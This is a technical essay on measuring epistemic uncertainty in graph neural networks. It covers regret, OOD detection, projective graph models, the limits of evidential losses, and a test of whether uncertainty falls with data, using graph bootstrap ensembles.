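*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* contrasts this ratio with regret, the loss that knowing the true class probabilities would avoid. If a paper's true probabilities are 60% and 40% and the network predicts 90% and 10%, the regret under logarithmic loss is 0.45 bits, regardless of how familiar the paper is. The regret is zero if the network predicts the probabilities exactly, even for a garbled paper. For a Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected value of this regret, so regret is a natural standard for judging mutual information.

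Measuring regret requires the true probabilities. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* estimates them from images labelled by many people, about fifty per image in one dataset, and ranks fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they identify regret. On that dataset, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with a ranking by how well the methods detect similar OOD images, and 0.04 with a ranking by how well they detect very different ones. On a dataset of faces with estimated ages, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. The rankings therefore disagreed by different amounts on different datasets, and none of the datasets was a graph.

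Li and colleagues' most direct argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs is that it shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. In an experiment with a Bayesian final layer, more training images made detection worse. But the argument holds only if the data determine every parameter that matters for the unfamiliar input. If a word never appears in training, more papers without it can't determine its weight, so a Bayesian model can stay uncertain about papers that contain it. A network trained on 140 labelled papers also has far less than unlimited data.

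OOD tests remain useful when the user's goal is detection, such as finding corrupted records or a new field of research. They also don't need repeated labels, which node datasets rarely have. And they expose failures that are bad by any standard. For example, the GCN ensemble was wrong about 60% of the noisy papers and more certain about them than about ordinary ones. But OOD tests cannot show whether a score measures a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce, because the graph and the labels stay fixed.

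## Tests that add more nodes and labels

Retraining a model on more of the same graph is a direct way to check whether its epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Meneghini and colleagues built such a test for node classification in October 2026.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that when training examples are independent, a Bayesian classifier's mutual information eventually falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. This holds if the model can represent the true probabilities and meets some standard conditions. For a coin of unknown bias, the mutual information is roughly 0.03 bits after 25 tosses and 0.0014 bits after 500.

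### The same graph, only larger

Adding nodes may not give more data from the same kind of graph, the way more tosses give more data about the same coin. Suppose a random process links each node to about four others, whatever the size of the graph. Two nodes then link with probability 0.04 in a graph of 100 nodes and 0.004 in a graph of 1,000. If we pick 100 nodes at random from the larger graph, each links to only 0.4 of the others on average, far fewer than in a graph of 100 nodes from the same process.

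Shalizi and Rinaldo (2011), in *Consistency under Sampling of Exponential Random Graph Models*, call a family of graph models projective if deleting nodes from a large graph leaves exactly the distribution that the same parameters give for a smaller graph.

The stochastic block model is projective. It puts each node in a block at random and links two nodes with a probability that depends only on their blocks, such as 0.85 within a block and 0.02 between blocks. Deleting a node doesn't change the link probabilities among the remaining nodes. A model that favours triangles is not projective, because a new node can complete triangles with existing links, which changes how likely those links are.

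Projective models of this kind produce dense graphs. In the block graphs that Meneghini and colleagues generated, the average number of links per node rose from 70 at 500 nodes to 1,404 at 10,000, whereas CoraML averages about 5. Schweinberger, Krivitsky and Butts (2017), in *A note on the role of projectivity in likelihood-based inference*, point out that many real networks are probably not projective, since different processes may shape small and large networks. They also give an example of a sparse, non-projective model whose parameter can still be learned more and more accurately as the graph grows. Learning therefore does not require projectivity, although projectivity makes the test easier to interpret.

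### Two conditions for a consistent predictor

Meneghini and colleagues average the epistemic uncertainty over all nodes and call a predictor consistent if it meets two conditions:

1. The expected average never rises as the graph grows, and it falls at some point.
2. The predicted distributions close in on the best possible class probabilities, those that someone who knew the process exactly would give.

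The second condition rules out models that become more certain without learning anything. With two classes, a model that predicts Dir($n$, $n$) for every node of an $n$-node graph meets the first condition, but it always gives each class a probability of 1/2.

### Evidence set by a training constant

Most of the evidential models cannot meet these conditions even with unlimited data. They use the loss of the graph posterior network (GPN) or a variant of it, which for a node with label $y$ and a predicted distribution $Q$ over its class probabilities $\theta$ is

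$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\left[-\log \theta_y\right] - \lambda H[Q]$$

Now suppose the node's true class probabilities are $p$, so that label $c$ occurs with probability $p_c$. Averaging the loss over the possible labels and multiplying it by $\nu = 1/\lambda$ gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\left[\sum_c \nu p_c \log \theta_c\right] - H[Q] = \text{KL}\left[Q \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1 + \nu p)\right] + \text{constant}$$

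The two sides match because the density of Dir($1 + \nu p$) is proportional to $\prod_c \theta_c^{\nu p_c}$. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best prediction is Dir($1 + \nu p$). Since the probabilities $p_c$ sum to one, the total added evidence is $\nu$, however many nodes the model was trained on.

Someone who counted $n$ labels drawn with these probabilities would end up close to Dir($1 + np$), and their uncertainty would shrink as $n$ grew. The loss puts the constant $\nu$ where the count should be. For a node with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the results are:

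| $\lambda$ | Best prediction | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Dir(8, 3, 2) | 1.23 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 0.01 | Dir(71, 21, 11) | 1.17 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 0.001 | Dir(701, 201, 101) | 1.16 bits | 0.0014 bits |

The aleatoric part also depends on $\lambda$, although the true entropy of this node's class is always 1.16 bits.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved this result for independent examples. When they trained evidential networks on growing datasets, accuracy improved but average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. Meneghini and colleagues extended the proof to graphs, where it covers GPN and CUQ-GNN. LOP-GPN mixes several such distributions, so its epistemic uncertainty is their average uncertainty plus their disagreement, and the average stays above zero even if the disagreement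 disappears.

The argument does not apply to Zhao and colleagues' kernel network because its prior becomes more concentrated as labels accumulate, instead of staying fixed. But the prior may concentrate on the wrong probabilities. If 62% of a node's labelled neighbours share its class, the kernel's estimate for that class tends towards about 62%, even if the node's features make the class almost certain. The network also uses dropout at a fixed rate, which can keep its predictions varying however much data it has.

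### Growing two artificial graphs

Meneghini and colleagues ran the test on two kinds of artificial graph, each with seven classes and 12 noisy features per node. One was a stochastic block model with seven blocks. The other was the decay graph, in which each node had a hidden position between 0 and 1 and the probability of a link fell exponentially with the distance between positions. Nodes 0.1 apart had a 22% chance of being linked, and nodes 0.3 apart had a 1% chance.

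They generated 20 separate graphs of each kind, each with 10,000 nodes, and cut each down to its first 500, 910, 1,657, 3,017 and 5,493 nodes, giving six sizes including the full graph. They trained on 5% of the nodes at each size, so the number of labels rose from 25 to 500, and each larger training set included the smaller ones.

The epistemic uncertainty of GPN, LOP-GPN, CUQ-GNN and the two versions of GPN with distance penalties stayed roughly constant. The kernel network's uncertainty fell, which is consistent with the theory, but was still well above zero at 10,000 nodes. Changing $\lambda$ also changed the models' aleatoric uncertainty on the same graph.

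Some of the flat curves are weak evidence because the models had learned little. GPN with the penalty on evidence averaged 16% accuracy, barely above the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes, and GPN without the penalty averaged 56% on the decay graph. But CUQ-GNN with APPNP averaged 94% on that graph and its uncertainty did not fall either, so poor learning cannot explain the whole result.

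### Ensembles trained on redrawn graphs

The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same graph, so their disagreement does not reflect the fact that the same process could have produced a different graph, which is an important source of uncertainty. A bootstrap imitates this variation by resampling or reweighting the data before each training run. Jain and Bates proved that, for independent examples and under suitable conditions, the bootstrap's mutual information approaches the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows.

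Meneghini and colleagues adapted the idea to graphs with a method from *LOBSTUR* (Jeong and Donnat, 2025). For each node, they found the 20 most similar nodes and used those nodes' links to estimate link probabilities. If 5 of the 20 nodes most like $i$ link to $j$, and 3 of the 20 most like $j$ link to $i$, the probability of a link between $i$ and $j$ is the average of 25% and 15%, or 20%. They then redrew every link at random using these probabilities and kept all features and labels.

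A graph bootstrap ensemble contains 100 networks, trained on 25 redrawn graphs with four seeds each. Let $\bar{\theta}_b$ be the average prediction of the four networks trained on graph $b$, and $\bar{\theta}$ the average of all 100. The epistemic uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{\theta}) - \frac{1}{25}\sum_b H(\bar{\theta}_b)}_{\text{between graphs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{25}\sum_b \left[H(\bar{\theta}_b) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_s H(\theta_{b,s})\right]}_{\text{between seeds}}$$

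In a smaller example with two graphs and two seeds, suppose the networks' predicted probabilities of a class are 0.9 and 0.7 on one graph and 0.5 and 0.3 on the other. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.16 bits, of which 0.12 come from the graphs and 0.04 from the seeds.

The table gives the fall in average epistemic uncertainty between 500 and 10,000 nodes:

| Network | Decay graph | Block graph |
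|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94% | 94% |
| APPNP | 91% | 92% |
| Graph attention network | 61% | 34% |

The number of labels grew by a factor of 20, so uncertainty proportional to $1/n$ would fall by 95%. The GCN and APPNP came close to this, although no theorem yet guarantees that rate on graphs. The attention network did worse because its predictions still varied between seeds. On the block graph, its uncertainty had fallen by 42% at an intermediate size but then rose, which violates the first condition.

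In ordinary ensembles of ten networks, disagreement among members did not consistently decline with more nodes and labels. This adds to Vieira and colleagues' finding that ensemble members disagree too little. Having only ten members cannot explain the lack of a consistent decline, since that lowers measured disagreement by roughly a tenth at every graph size.

A more serious problem is that the bootstrap found similar nodes by using the hidden positions that had generated the graph. The ordinary ensembles did not have this information, and neither would a real user. On the decay graph, APPNP's accuracy averaged 95% in the bootstrap ensemble and 81% in the ordinary one, with the same network settings. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of including variation between graphs in the uncertainty.

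The evidence for the second condition is also thinner. Meneghini and colleagues compared the bootstrap predictions with those of networks trained on new graphs from the true process, using a distance with a maximum of 1. For the GCN on the decay graph, the distance was 0.21 at both 500 and 10,000 nodes. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from one class to another gives a distance of 0.2. The distance should have shrunk with more nodes if both sets of predictions were settling on the same probabilities, though Meneghini and colleagues describe the result as good agreement.

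### Falling with data and rising with distance

A model can pass this test without being more uncertain about distant nodes. For example, a model whose uncertainty was $1/n$ bits at every node would satisfy the first condition but have an AUROC of 50% on any test with OOD nodes. Even a fully consistent predictor could be confident about a garbled paper, because both conditions cover only nodes from the process that generated the graph.

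The growing graphs also contain few distant nodes. On the decay graph, a node has on average about three labelled neighbours when the graph has 500 nodes and 62 when it has 10,000. Even at the smallest size, roughly 95% of the test nodes are one hop from a training node.

The bootstrap ensembles' results on CiteSeer show how far apart the two goals can be. The table gives the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty in percent, with the ordinary ensemble first and the bootstrap ensemble second:

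| Network | Left-out classes | Binary noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 67.4 / 35.5 | 46.1 / 15.4 | 58.1 / 97.0 |
| APPNP | 54.5 / 39.9 | 23.8 / 12.5 | 76.7 / 77.7 |
| Graph attention network | 56.5 / 54.8 | 45.8 / 41.8 | 86.2 / 100.0 |

The bootstrap improved results with Gaussian noise but worsened them in the other two tests. With binary noise, the bootstrap ensembles classified only 36% to 41% of the altered papers correctly, compared with about 67% of ordinary ones, yet their epistemic uncertainty was lower for the altered papers. Their total uncertainty was still usually higher for the altered papers, with AUROCs of 76% to 89%.

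Poor resampling may be part of the reason. Without hidden positions, Meneghini and colleagues judged similarity by shared neighbours. In their redrawn graphs, the share of CiteSeer's links that join papers of the same class fell from 74% to 45%, and the average clustering coefficient fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Jeong and Donnat's original method also lowered the coefficient, from 0.14 to 0.03. The adapted version breaks up triangles because it draws links independently. If three links each have a probability of 20%, all three appear together less than 1% of the time.

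Conversely, uncertainty can rise with distance but never fall as data accumulate. A model that gave every familiar node 1,000 units of evidence and every unfamiliar node none would separate them perfectly at any graph size, but its uncertainty about familiar nodes would never change. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks behave much like this and are better described as energy-based OOD detectors than as measures of epistemic uncertainty. In their image experiments, a smaller $\lambda$ always improved OOD detection, so tuning for AUROC can raise the evidence for reasons unrelated to the amount of data.

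The two properties are compatible. In the Gaussian process on the five-node path, an exact label at node 1 leaves nodes 3 and 4 with variances of 0.44 and 0.47. A second label at node 5 lowers these to 0.43 and 0.38, and uncertainty is now highest at node 3, the farthest from any label.

Active learning instead adds labels by using a score to choose which examples people should label next. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* tested regret, the avoidable part of a model's loss, as that score. On one collection of image datasets, choosing the images with the most regret worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. A useful label has to improve predictions for other examples too. In a citation network, labelling an isolated paper with strange text might settle that paper's class but improve almost no other predictions.

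### From artificial graphs to real ones

The redrawn graphs differ only in their edges, so the ensemble doesn't capture how the predictions vary with the choice of labelled nodes. With 25 training labels, a different random choice could change the predictions considerably. Jeong and Donnat's original method also resamples features and can resample nodes, but Meneghini and colleagues kept both fixed so that every network had the same classification task.

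The method is also slow. Redrawing OGBN-Arxiv 25 times took about 2.3 hours, not including the time to train the 100 networks. For images, Shen and colleagues reduce the later computation by training one evidential network to imitate a bootstrap ensemble, though they still have to train the ensemble first. The network's epistemic uncertainty did fall with more data, and it was among the best methods at detecting OOD images.

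Standard benchmarks cannot replace the artificial graphs, because each provides one finished graph with no way to draw more of it. Meneghini and colleagues suggest using networks that grow over time, such as citation networks. However, citation habits change, so a model's uncertainty about newer papers might rightly increase. Schweinberger and colleagues suggest that more data could also mean more networks of similar size, such as the friendship networks of additional schools. A test based on this idea would work for sparse graphs and would not need a projective model.
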